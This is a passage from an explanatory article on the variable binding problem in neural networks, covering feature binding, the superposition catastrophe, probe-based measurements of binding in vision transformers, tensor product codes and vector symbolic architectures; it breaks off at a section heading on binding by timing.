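# The variable binding problem in neural networks: attaching symbolic variables to objects in raw sensory input

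## What it means to bind a variable to an object

The variable binding problem is the question of how a neural network can tie a placeholder, such as the name A, to one particular thing and keep the two together while it reasons. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and neuroscience have worked on it since at least the 1980s. The problem arises because nothing in the basic design of a neural network corresponds to a variable, although networks can learn directly from images, sound and text. Conventional computer programs handle variables easily, but people have to supply the symbols. A machine that reasons about the individual objects it sees through a camera needs both to learn from raw input and to handle variables.

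Suppose a robot's camera points at a table with a red block on the left and a blue block on the right. A person names the red block A and the blue block B, then tells the robot to "put A on B". To obey, the robot's controller needs something inside it that stands for A and leads the gripper to the red block, even after the block has moved. The camera provides only a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, none of which is labelled A.

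### What a variable does

In a program, a variable is a named place that can hold any value. The statement x := 5 puts 5 there, and a later x := 7 replaces the 5 with 7. Every instruction that mentions x operates on whatever x currently holds. A programmer could therefore write the robot's task as one procedure, put(x, y): move the gripper to x, close it, lift, move above y, lower, open. For "put A on B", the program sets x to A and y to B. The same procedure works for "put B on A" and, if someone adds a green block C, for "put C on A".

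Rules about the world need variables because a variable separates the operation from the thing it operates on, so the operation carries over to new things. "An unsupported block falls" means that for any x, if x is a block and nothing supports x, then x falls. Without the x, a system needs one rule for the red block and another for the blue one, and it can't make a prediction for the green block until it acquires a third. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the example of the rule "X barks if X is a dog", which covers every dog, whereas a system without variables needs a rule for each dog by name.

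Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, define variable binding as "the transitory or permanent tying together of two bits of information". One bit is a variable, such as X in algebra or the subject of a sentence. The other is an "arbitrary instantiation" of it, such as a number, a vector or a word. A conventional computer binds variables automatically because it has fixed registers, memory that it can address by location, and hard-coded operations. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), who use this definition in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, note that researchers have disputed for decades how a brain could do it, or how the ability could emerge when a learning algorithm optimises a network.

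The words "transitory" and "arbitrary" make this definition demanding. A binding may have to last only a few seconds, because the person can reassign A to the blue block after the first task. The variable may also take any value, including one absent from the training data. A network that reports "A is red" because A was red in its training images has learned an association between A and red, and it will fail when someone gives the name A to a green block.

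In the robot example, the **object** is the block, a thing in the physical or depicted world. The **entity variable** is a placeholder inside the model that stands for one object and can take any object as its value. *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes et al., 2019) makes this distinction and presents OP3, a model that learned to stack blocks from raw images. Binding the variable means filling it with information about one object, such as the red block's colour, size and position. The model must also link the name A, a symbol in the instruction, to that same variable. If either the binding or the link to the name is wrong, the gripper goes to the wrong block.

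### Problems that look the same

The phrase "binding problem" comes from brain research. Different groups of neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion, so the brain needs some way to put the features of one object back together. Christoph von der Malsburg drew wide attention to this problem in 1981, and *The What and Why of Binding* (von der Malsburg, 1999) treated it as part of the question of what data structure the brain uses to represent information. The phrase has since been applied to several different problems. According to *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, a review by Feldman distinguished binding problems in coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding, and the robot faces the last two.

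**Feature binding** means recording which features belong to the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by describing a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code has an entry for each feature, which is 1 if that feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The object code has an entry for each possible object, defined as a particular combination of features, which is 1 if that object is present. For example, suppose the features are red, blue, left and right. If a red block is on the left and a blue block is on the right, the feature code is (1, 1, 1, 1). Swapping the blocks doesn't change the feature code, but the objects marked in the object code change from "red-left" and "blue-right" to "red-right" and "blue-left".

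Huang and colleagues then define binding information as I(O; Z), the number of bits that a network's internal representation Z carries about the object code O. If the two arrangements are equally likely, a representation that preserves only the feature code carries zero bits, while one that preserves the pairing carries the one bit that determines whether the gripper moves left or right. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, do not always preserve this pairing. In a 2024 test that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a model described one cell of a puzzle grid as "a triangle with an X inside", although the two shapes came from neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images.

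A network can solve feature binding without binding variables. For example, a network with an output unit for every pair of colour and position, such as "red block on the left" and "red block on the right", can correctly report which colour is where. But when the red block slides from left to right, one unit turns off and another turns on, and nothing in the network represents it as the same block, so a variable A has nothing to stay attached to. Conversely, x = 5 in algebra binds a variable without any features to bind.

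Image segmentation, the division of an image's pixels into regions, is also easy to confuse with binding. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) distinguishes segmentation, which only partitions an image into masks, from object-centric learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to describe a scene as a set of objects, which also gives each object its own representation. Segmentation software could outline both blocks and so give the robot something to aim at, but a mask doesn't record a block's weight or establish that region 1 in this video frame is the same thing as region 2 in the next. If a hand passes in front of the blue block, the block's mask disappears, although B is still on the table and "put A on B" still makes sense.

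**Grounding** means connecting an internal symbol or variable to the thing in the world it is about. In the classic statement of the problem, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol's meaning could belong to a system itself instead of depending on the people who interpret it. He compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to further entries. Harnad thought the usual proposal, connecting the symbols to a camera or some other sensor, badly underestimated the difficulty, because the hard part is picking out the objects the symbols refer to.

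A classical planning program shows variable binding without grounding. Given the facts on(A, table) and on(B, table), it sets x to A and y to B and returns a correct plan. If someone removes both blocks, it returns the same plan, because only the person who typed the facts connects A to the red block. An image classifier is close to the opposite case. It has learned detectors for the visual features that separate blocks from cups, and Harnad proposed that elementary symbols get their meaning from such detectors. But the label "block" names a category and fits both blocks equally well, so it doesn't pick out an individual block as A does.

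### The parts of a neural network

A neural network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a table of numbers, called weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Each number in the output is the activity of one unit. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and only the activity changes from one input to the next. The encoder is the part of a network that turns raw input, such as pixels, into vectors for later processing.

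Most encoders produce distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. The red block, for example, might be represented by units that respond to redness together with units that respond to straight edges. This lets a network represent an object it has never encountered as a new combination of familiar features, an advantage that Li traces to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1990. But when the same units encode several objects at once, the information about which features belong to which object can be lost, a failure called the superposition catastrophe.

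Fixed weights also make binding difficult. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that the architecture and weights of an ordinary network largely determine how information flows, and that both are fixed by the end of training. A program can assign a new value to x at any time. To bind A to the left block now and to the right block a minute later, a network needs to route information according to its current input.

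Attention provides such routes. The network compares a query vector q with a key vector kᵢ for each item i, such as a small patch of the image. It converts the resulting scores into positive numbers aᵢ that add up to 1, and it returns the weighted average a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is a vector with the content of item i. If the query matches redness, the patches on the red block might together receive 0.95 of the total and the rest of the image 0.05, so the output mostly describes the red block. When the block moves, the large values of aᵢ shift to the patches it now covers, without further training. Greff and colleagues describe attention between objects as a kind of soft variable binding.

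The network also needs somewhere to keep the result. An entity variable usually takes the form of a **slot**, one of several separate vectors in a network that are each reserved for one object. But separate storage alone does not produce a variable. Marblestone and colleagues report von der Malsburg's objection to the idea that the brain has "buffers", distinct groups of neurons for distinct variables. If each buffer learns its own code, the pattern for "chair" in buffer 1 has nothing in common with the one in buffer 2, and whatever the system learns about one is useless for the other. A robot built that way would have to learn separately for A and for B that blocks fall. Slot-based networks usually avoid this by applying the same weights to every slot, so all slots share a format and a rule learned on one works on the others.

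### Segregation, representation and composition

Greff and colleagues think the neural networks of 2020 generalised less well than people because of the binding problem. They define it as an inability "to dynamically and flexibly bind information that is distributed throughout the network" and divide it into three subproblems according to what the binding is for.

*Segregation* means forming entities from raw input. The robot has to treat some pixels as one block, others as a second block, and the rest as table. The right grouping depends on the task. It helps to treat a stack of chairs as one object when carrying it to another room, but as separate objects when counting the chairs. Greff and colleagues argue that useful objects vary too much for labelled examples to cover, so a network has to learn what counts as an object mostly without supervision.

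*Representation* concerns keeping the entities apart once they are inside the network. Information about A must not interfere with information about B, and the features of one object have to appear and disappear together. The entities also need a common format, because otherwise the network could not tell whether A is wider than B.

*Composition* means building structures out of entities and relations. "A is on B" and "B is on A" contain the same objects and relation but describe different towers. The representation of a red block should stay the same whether the block is above or below another, so that what the network has learned about the block applies in both positions. Composition also lets a network infer facts that no single observation contains. In an example from Greff and colleagues, a circle outweighs a square on a scale, and then a star outweighs the circle. A network that represents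 "heavier than" as a relation between any two objects can infer that the star outweighs the square without seeing them compared.

Greff and colleagues use "variable binding" mainly when discussing composition, to mean tying an object's representation to a role in a relation, such as "the thing on top". Veerapaneni and colleagues use it for the step from pixels to entity variables. In both cases a placeholder takes a value, and "put A on B" requires both kinds of binding. The robot has to assign the red block to an entity variable, then assign that entity to the role of the thing on top.

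The subproblems can't simply be solved in order, because a failure in one can require revising another. Greff and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The old man the boat". Most readers first group "the old man" as a unit and then find that the sentence has no verb. They have to regroup the words, with "the old" as subject and "man" as verb. The robot would face the same problem if it lifted A and B came up too, because someone had glued the blocks together. Treating them as two movable objects would then give wrong predictions, so it would do better to treat them as one.

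A hybrid system, in which a neural network handles perception and a conventional program does the reasoning, might avoid much of this. Greff and colleagues object that such hybrids need more engineering for each task, and that the rigid interface prevents the two halves from adapting to each other. They add that the brain evidently manages without explicit symbols. These are reasons to prefer a single network, but they do not show that a hybrid must fail. The conventional program provides exact variables automatically, but the hybrid must still segregate the input into objects. If the network reports one block where there are two, the program will reason correctly from a wrong description of the scene.

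Researchers still use the three-part division to find out where a system goes wrong. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected vision systems to large language models and compared slots with dense patch features, which give each small square of the image its own vector without trying to give each object one. The patch features led to better answers in nearly every comparison. They were better at segregation, separating objects more accurately than the slots did, and the slots' representations had lost detail about an object's category and position. This is evidence against the slot methods of 2026 more than against entity variables as such, because models using patch features also made binding errors, which Dey and colleagues traced mainly to the language model.

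## How a network loses track of which feature belongs to which object

A network can detect every colour and shape in a scene and still lose track of which colour goes with which shape. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, described a four-unit case of this problem in 1961, which von der Malsburg retells in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. One unit responds to a triangle anywhere in view and another to a square anywhere in view. A third responds to any object in the upper half of the visual field and a fourth to any object in the lower half. An output unit has to report a square in the upper half, so it switches on whenever the "square" and "upper" units are both active.

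This works when there is only one object. If a triangle appears above a square, the units for triangle, square, top and bottom all become active, and the output unit wrongly signals a square at the top.

A square above a triangle and a triangle above a square both produce the activity (1, 1, 1, 1), so the output unit must give the same answer for both, and more training can't change that. Extra layers after this point don't help either, because the information about which shape is on top is already lost.

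The same thing happens with colour and shape. A red square with a blue circle activates the units for red, blue, square and circle, and so does a blue square with a red circle.

Spreading each feature over many units does not necessarily avoid the problem. Suppose each colour has its own pattern u over a thousand units, each shape has its own pattern v, and the network represents an object by adding the two. A red square and a blue circle then produce u(red) + v(square) + u(blue) + v(circle). A blue square and a red circle produce the same four terms in a different order, so the total is the same. Von der Malsburg named this the superposition catastrophe, in which the feature cells of all the objects in view fuse "into one indistinct whole".

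Machine learning researchers could overlook the problem for a long time because of the data they used. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber point out in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) that many popular image datasets showed one object per picture. A network can score well on such pictures with a code that would fail if a second object appeared.

### One unit for every combination

An obvious solution is to give the network conjunctive units, which each represent a combination of features, such as "red square" or "red circle". The two scenes then activate different units, which removes the ambiguity.

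A network needs many more conjunctive units than separate feature units. Representing 8 colours and 8 shapes takes 16 separate feature units or 64 conjunctive units. Adding 8 sizes raises the totals to 24 and 512, and adding 8 positions raises them to 32 and 4,096. Each new kind of feature adds 8 units to the first total but multiplies the second by 8. In von der Malsburg's view, every neuron responds to some combination of inputs, but neurons can't cover all the combinations, whose number grows faster than the number of neurons. He also objects that a brain or network can't produce a conjunctive unit at the moment it needs one. It has to develop the unit beforehand, over many examples, so it has no unit for an object with a new combination of features.

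Conjunctive units also lack a common format. In the 64-unit code, the vectors for a red square and a blue square differ in two entries, and so do the vectors for a red square and a blue circle, so the code doesn't reflect that the red and blue squares have the same shape. A later layer that has to detect whether two objects have the same shape must learn, case by case, which 224 of the 2,016 possible pairs of units qualify. Greff and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma for ordinary networks. If a network gives each object its own features to avoid the superposition catastrophe, it can no longer easily compare the objects.

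The count of 64 assumes that each unit stands for a single combination, an assumption O'Reilly and Busby reject in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*. Their simplest example has three colours (red, green, blue), three shapes (square, circle, triangle) and two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Six feature units can't represent which colour goes with which shape, so O'Reilly and Busby add a seventh that switches on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Whichever two colours and two shapes appear, one of the two possible pairings contains at least one of those three objects and the other contains none. For instance, the unit is on for a red circle with a green square but off for a red square with a green circle. Seven units are therefore enough to distinguish every case, whereas a full set of conjunctive units would need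 nine.

The trick works only with two objects. If three objects use all three colours and all three shapes, there are six possible ways to pair the colours with the shapes, and one on-off unit can't tell six cases apart. A realistic network would have to learn many such overlapping units.

O'Reilly and Busby trained a network to test whether it could keep track of which feature belonged to which object. Its input was a 4 × 4 grid of locations with 8 feature units at each, and every picture contained two objects, side by side or one above the other. The network had to answer questions such as "what is at this location?" and "where is this object relative to the other?" It had 200 hidden units, the units between input and output, and there were 62,400 possible pictures. After training on about a quarter of them, it answered about 95% of questions correctly when familiar objects appeared in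 new places. When neither object had appeared in training, its error rate levelled off at about 15% despite further training.

This is good evidence against the claim that conjunctive coding must need a unit per combination and can't generalise, but weaker evidence that the binding problem goes away. The number of pictures proves little by itself, since 16 on-off units already have 65,536 states. The input was also already sorted by location, so the network only had to keep track of which features came from the same place, not work it out. And each picture contained only two objects. O'Reilly and Busby do not think these codes are sufficient for the brain, and expect that it also needs attention to pick out one object at a time. Greff and colleagues, who cite the paper, doubt that such codes can provide separation, a common format and the other properties they require of object representations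 all at once.

### How much of the pairing survives

Real networks fall between a pure list of features and a perfect record of the objects. Huang and colleagues proposed a way to measure where a network falls in this range. Their binding information, I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), is the number of bits that a representation Z carries about the object code O. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before observing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards. When N scenes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits.

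The main test used a synthetic dataset, ColorShape, with 8 colours and 8 shapes, making 64 possible objects. For each picture, the experimenters picked 6 colours and 6 shapes, chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every picked colour and shape appeared, and scattered the 18 objects without overlap. The pictures held back for testing covered 131 different feature codes, so H(F) = log₂ 131 ≈ 7.0 bits. For each feature code there are 8,058,525,440 ways to choose the objects, which adds 32.9 bits, so H(O) is 39.9 bits.

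A representation that recorded every feature perfectly but no pairings would leave eight billion possible scenes. It would still score 7.0 bits of binding information, about 18% of the total, because knowing which colours and shapes are present rules out many objects. Huang and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, I(O; Z | F), which subtracts the information about features, I(F; Z), from I(O; Z). A representation of the features alone scores zero on this measure, and the maximum is 32.9 bits.

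Nobody can calculate H(O | Z) directly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues estimated it with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to find out what can be read from it. Each probe predicted whether one particular object, such as a red square, was in the picture, given Z and the right answers for the objects earlier in the list. The sum of the probes' losses, in bits, equals H(O | Z) plus a penalty for any difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Because this penalty is never negative, the loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error, and the probes therefore give a minimum for the binding information.

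The network tested was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and represents each with a vector called a patch token. These vectors exchange information through attention over many layers. An additional vector, the summary token, collects information about the whole image. The probes recovered the following amounts on the test pictures.

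| Part of the network | Kind of probe | Binding information (of 39.9 bits) | Beyond features (of 32.9 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 (14.3%) | 0.3 (0.8%) |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 (44.9%) | 12.5 (37.9%) |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 (48.5%) | 13.9 (42.4%) |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 (92.2%) | 31.0 (94.1%) |

The summary token holds a little under half of the binding information, and the full set of patch tokens holds nearly all of it. Both encode the features themselves about equally well. Probes for colours and shapes removed 91.2% of a simple baseline's errors when they read the summary token and 91.6% when they read the patch tokens. The 17-bit difference is therefore almost entirely information about which colours go with which shapes. In this network, the superposition catastrophe happens mostly when many patch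 vectors are reduced to one summary vector.

Even the summary token keeps some information about which feature belongs to which object. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted entries of the vector, recovered almost no information beyond the features themselves. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply entries with each other, recovered 12.5 bits. Huang and colleagues then tested a restricted quadratic probe that had to detect "red square" by multiplying a general "red" component by a general "square" component, and to reuse the same "red" component for every other red object. It recovered only 2.4 bits less. The summary token therefore stores part of the pairing systematically, as products of colour and shape. Several earlier studies had concluded that vision-language models treat an image as an unordered bag of features, but Huang and colleagues note that those analyses relied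 mainly on linear probes, which would have missed this information.

The probe for the patch tokens instead used attention, with a learned query for each object, to average them. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on a patch that the object covered. The patch tokens preserve the pairing largely because they record red and square in the same place. A robot controller that received only the summary token might detect a red block and a blue block but fail to identify which is on the left, while one that received all the patch tokens could do so.

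Vision-language models usually receive all the patch tokens. If their image encoders resemble DINOv2 in this respect, the language model receives the information needed to avoid binding errors. This fits Dey and colleagues' finding that such errors came mainly from the language model.

Huang and colleagues also measured binding under harder conditions, using a pooled representation made of the summary token and the average of the patch tokens. In computer-generated scenes of simple solids, they lowered the camera so that the objects hid more of one another. The share of the pairing information that probes could recover from DINOv2 fell steadily, from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the share fell as the number of colours and shapes grew, though not exponentially. Raising CLIP's image resolution from 224 to 336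 pixels a side increased the share from 47.7% to 56.4% on a version of ColorShape with 7 colours and 7 shapes, but made almost no difference for the solids.

### What a probe cannot show

Huang and colleagues prove that internal processing cannot increase the binding information beyond what the input contains. In ColorShape, every picture fixes its own object code, so the input contains all of the binding information and an ideal decoder would score 100% on the raw pixels. The 92.2% score for DINOv2's patch tokens is therefore less impressive than it looks, but it does show that a fairly simple decoder is enough to extract the information from them.

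A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may read out information that the model's later layers can't access. The attention probe also contributes to the result, since it learns from labelled examples where to attend for each object. A system without such a mechanism could hold the same patch tokens and still send the gripper to the wrong block. To show that a network relies on a binding, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

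The measure also depends on a list of features and objects fixed in advance, so it can't register a colour missing from the list. No two objects in the list can have exactly the same features, so two identical red squares count as two only if position is a feature. Because the measure covers only feature binding, even a score of 100% would not show that the representation contains a variable for the name A.

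### The objection that there is no binding problem

Some vision scientists think the feature-binding problem rests on a mistaken picture of the brain. In 2012 Vincent Di Lollo argued that it is ill-posed, and Wolfe (2012), in *The binding problem lives on*, defended the problem in the same journal. More recently, Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the brain never separates features and so has no need to bind them. They cite recordings of neurons that respond to several features at once, and a study of more than 300 stroke patients that found no consistent link between a deficit in one visual feature and damage to one brain region. They add that deep networks recognise objects without separating features or having a unit for every combination. They think this is possible because features in the natural world occur together in predictable ways. Certain colours go with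 certain textures in leaves and fruit, for example, so a visual system needs to represent only a small part of the possible combinations.

The dispute is partly about how to explain human errors. People who briefly see a red circle and a blue square sometimes report a blue circle, as though their visual system had made the same mistake as Rosenblatt's output unit. Scholte and de Haan think these errors, called illusory conjunctions, occur because laboratory experiments use arbitrary combinations of features, which removes the regularities that vision normally relies on.

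Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that some errors are too systematic for that. In one display, the red dots in the centre drift one way and the green dots the other, while in the periphery the pairing is reversed. People looking at the centre see the red dots in the periphery moving in the same direction as those in the centre. This display is artificial too, so it can't settle how often binding matters in everyday vision, but it does show that the human visual system can register colours and directions correctly and still combine them wrongly. That is hard to explain if it never handles the two separately. Arnold also points out that the stroke study, in which Scholte and de Haan took part, did link poor motion perception to damage in two particular regions.

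The two sides have moved closer on the cases that matter for reasoning. In *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025), Roelfsema and Serre maintained that perceiving coherent objects generally requires binding. Scholte and de Haan, replying in *Beyond binding* (2026), still hold that most natural scenes don't need an explicit binding step. But they accept that attention and related processes have to do the binding when natural regularities fail, as in clutter or occlusion, or when a task requires an explicit relation, such as "put A on B". Natural regularities don't help with that task either, because nothing about blocks makes the red one more likely to be on the left.

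Huang and colleagues' measurements of deep networks partly support Scholte and de Haan. DINOv2's patch tokens keep colour and shape together without any component built for binding, but its summary token loses more than half of the pairing information. Although these results come from ColorShape, which uses the kind of arbitrary stimuli that Scholte and de Haan distrust, the results on photographs were similar. In two sets drawn from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human-labelled objects and attributes, probes recovered between 39.9% and 47.0% of the pairing information from the pooled representations of DINOv2 and CLIP. These percentages are less certain than the synthetic ones because Huang and colleagues had to assume that the objects in a photograph occur independently of one another. Still, if natural regularities removed the problem, one would expect probes to recover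 clearly more from photographs than from arbitrary shapes, and they did not.

The rest of the objection is that a code organised by location makes binding unnecessary. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, are the standard example. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber describe them as a form of localised binding, since the features of two objects that are far enough apart never mix. However, the network has to compute every feature again at every position, which is reasonable for edges but wasteful for something as specific as a dog's face.

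Location also solves only part of the problem. Where one object partly hides another, a single patch can contain features of both. A large object covers many patches, and a code organised by location doesn't indicate that they belong together. It also doesn't keep track of a block that moves. Scholte and de Haan concede a version of this last point, arguing that the property that lets deep networks avoid the binding problem also ties them to the immediate input, so they can't maintain a stable representation of an object that is briefly out of sight.

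## Ways for a network to store a binding

The patch tokens of a vision transformer keep "red" and "square" together because both features come from the same place, but this stops helping once the block moves. To store "A is the red block" as a separate fact, a network needs a code for the pairing itself. If an earlier stage has already separated two blocks, and a person has said which is A and which is B, the network must store both pairings in the same set of units so that later layers can recover each one.

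### What the code has to support

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the day lacked the structure for binding. Their evidence was that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They contrasted systematicity with learning from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A robot that could carry out "put A on B" but not "put B on A" would have the same limitation.

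Fodor and Pylyshyn then examined a proposal from the network literature to mark each feature with its role. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" gives the same set, so the superposition catastrophe recurs with roles in place of colours. Larger features, such as "agent of a hating of Sally", would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

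Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a conventional symbol-processing machine, but objected that it would then be mere hardware for the older theory. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states this as a dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of symbols is no alternative to the symbolic theory. The second half matters for a theory of the mind, but it is no objection to using such a network in a robot, where a working implementation of variables would be a success.

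In 2002 the linguist Ray Jackendoff made the requirements more specific by posing four challenges for any neural explanation of language. Gayler addresses each in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. The first is scale. By Gayler's informal count, the full linguistic structure of "The little star's beside a big star" has about 130 elements and 160 relations between them, and a listener has to assemble this new structure in the time it takes to hear the sentence. The second, the "problem of 2", is that the sentence contains two stars, which a network must represent as the same kind of thing and still keep distinct. The third is variables, since a rule of grammar is a template whose gaps accept any item of the right type. The fourth is that the same structure must be storable in both short-term memory, which network models usually implement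 as activity, and long-term memory, which they implement as connection weights.

### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) developed a general way to encode bindings, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes any structure as a set of **roles**, or places, and **fillers**, the items that occupy them. For example, the name A can be a role and the red block its filler. Each role and filler gets its own vector. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector, an operation called the tensor product or, for two vectors, the outer product. To store several bindings, it adds the results.

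For example, suppose each block is described only by its width and height, so the red block is (2, 1) and the blue block is (1, 2). The role vector is (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. Multiplying each of the two filler entries by each of the two role entries gives four products, so the network needs four binding units.

| Binding unit | A with the red block | B with the blue block | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
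| Width × first role entry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Width × second role entry | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Height × first role entry | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Height × second role entry | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The network keeps only the last column, where each number generally mixes information about both blocks. To find out what A is, the network multiplies the column by A's role vector. This gives a width of 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and a height of 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), the red block. Multiplying by B's role vector gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and dividing by 2 again gives (1, 2), the blue block. The other block drops out each time because the role vectors are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0).

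If A were the blue block and B the red one, the last column would be 3, −1, 3, 1. The code therefore distinguishes the two assignments, whereas a plain sum of the four vectors would be the same for both.

The method depends on the choice of role vectors. Suppose B's vector were (1, 0), which overlaps with A's. The stored numbers would be 3, 2, 3, 1, and multiplying by A's vector and halving would give (2.5, 2), which is the red block plus half of the blue one. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead cancels B and recovers the red block, (2, 1). Such a read-out vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

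No read-out can separate all the fillers when the role vectors are linearly dependent. If role vectors have only two entries, any third one must be a combination of the first two. Suppose C is (1, 0), which is half of A's original vector plus half of B's, and nothing is bound to it. Reading out C from the table above returns (3, 3), a large block that isn't in the scene. No other read-out vector helps, because any vector that cancels both A and B also cancels C. Smolensky notes that n independent patterns need at least n units, and he proves that a network can extract every filler exactly within that capacity.

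Even independent roles leave some ambiguity. Suppose a robot remembers two towers, red on green and blue on yellow, by adding up the bindings for "top" and "bottom". The total is the same as for red on yellow and blue on green. Smolensky gives the equivalent case for two-letter strings, and no choice of vectors avoids the problem. Treating each tower's whole code as a filler and binding it to a further role, such as "first tower", removes the ambiguity. The method can nest structures this way to any depth, but each level multiplies the number of units again.

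### Slots as a special case

If A's role vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), the four binding units hold 2, 1, 1, 2. The two units for the first role entry contain only the red block (2, 1), and the two for the second contain only the blue block (1, 2), so each pair is a slot. Smolensky calls these slots registers and observes that the great majority of network models at the time stored structures this way. One example was NETtalk, a program that learned to pronounce English and had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions.

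Slots are therefore tensor products whose role vectors each have a single 1. They have the same limit of one unit of role space per variable, but a later layer can read a slot without any multiplication. Slots cannot represent similarity between roles, because their role vectors do not overlap. In one of Smolensky's examples, by contrast, the roles are moments in time, and neighbouring moments have overlapping patterns that represent their closeness. When a network has to fill interchangeable slots from an image, it also has the separate problem of telling them apart.

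The slot code 2, 1, 1, 2 and the mixed code 3, 1, 3, −1 differ only by a change of coordinates, since the mixed code consists of the sum and difference of each pair in the slot code. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) emphasizes that, in general, stretching or rotating a tensor product code makes it hard for people to read but not for a network, because the next layer can undo the transformation. A network may therefore store variables without any units that look like slots, which matters when searching for bindings inside language models.

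Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remained in dispute. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several offered as replies and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. Smolensky's code supplies what systematicity requires, because "A on B" and "B on A" use the same four vectors in different pairings. But a network trained on such codes could still learn to act on one pairing and ignore the other, so systematic behavior depends on what the network learns.

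### Codes that stay the same size

With vectors of 1,000 entries, one tensor-product binding takes a million units, and binding the result to another role takes a billion. Gayler calls implementations of tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason. Vector symbolic architectures, which he advocates, compress the n² products of two n-entry vectors into n numbers, so the vector for a nested structure is no larger than the vector for a single item.

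The best-known member of the family is Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, which adds up the products along wrapped diagonals, an operation called circular convolution. In the block example, this gives 3 + (−1) = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. These two numbers can't store the width and height of both blocks. They preserve only the sum of A's width and height and the difference between B's, so the code would still be (2, 4) if A were 1 wide and 2 high instead of 2 wide and 1 high.

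Long random vectors make this loss tolerable. Gayler's own version binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. If all entries are +1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice cancels it, so multiplying A × red + B × blue by A gives red + (A × B × blue). The last term resembles no known item and acts as noise. The network compares the result with a stored list of known items and picks the closest, a step called clean-up. If two random vectors have 10,000 entries, their similarity is typically about 0.01 on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Adding the 160 relations in Jackendoff's sentence into one vector would then produce noise of about 0.13, while the right item would score about 1. With 1,000 entries the noise would be about 0.4, and among a few thousand candidates some wrong item would often win.

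These codes are smaller but less exact, and they depend on the list of stored values. A list works well for words, because a listener already knows most of them. It works less well for perception, because the robot's red block may have a width and position that aren't on the list, and clean-up would replace them with the nearest stored ones.

Gayler's answer to the problem of 2 has a similar weakness. Adding little × star to red × star gives (little + red) × star, which could also describe one little red star. He therefore gives each object its own label, calculated by shuffling the entries of its description, and binds the label to the description. Two objects with identical descriptions get identical labels, which Gayler considers reasonable. But if the description includes position, the label changes whenever the object moves, so it can't keep a name attached to a moving block.

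The codes handle the third challenge well. Binding x to b produces a substitution, and multiplying x × y by it gives b × y, so one operation replaces a variable with its value wherever it occurs. On the fourth, Gayler argues that the real mismatch is in format, since network models usually hold short-term items as vectors and long-term ones as weight matrices. The binding operation is easy to build, but he concedes that no existing system could decide from the input what to combine with what.

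### Binding by timing

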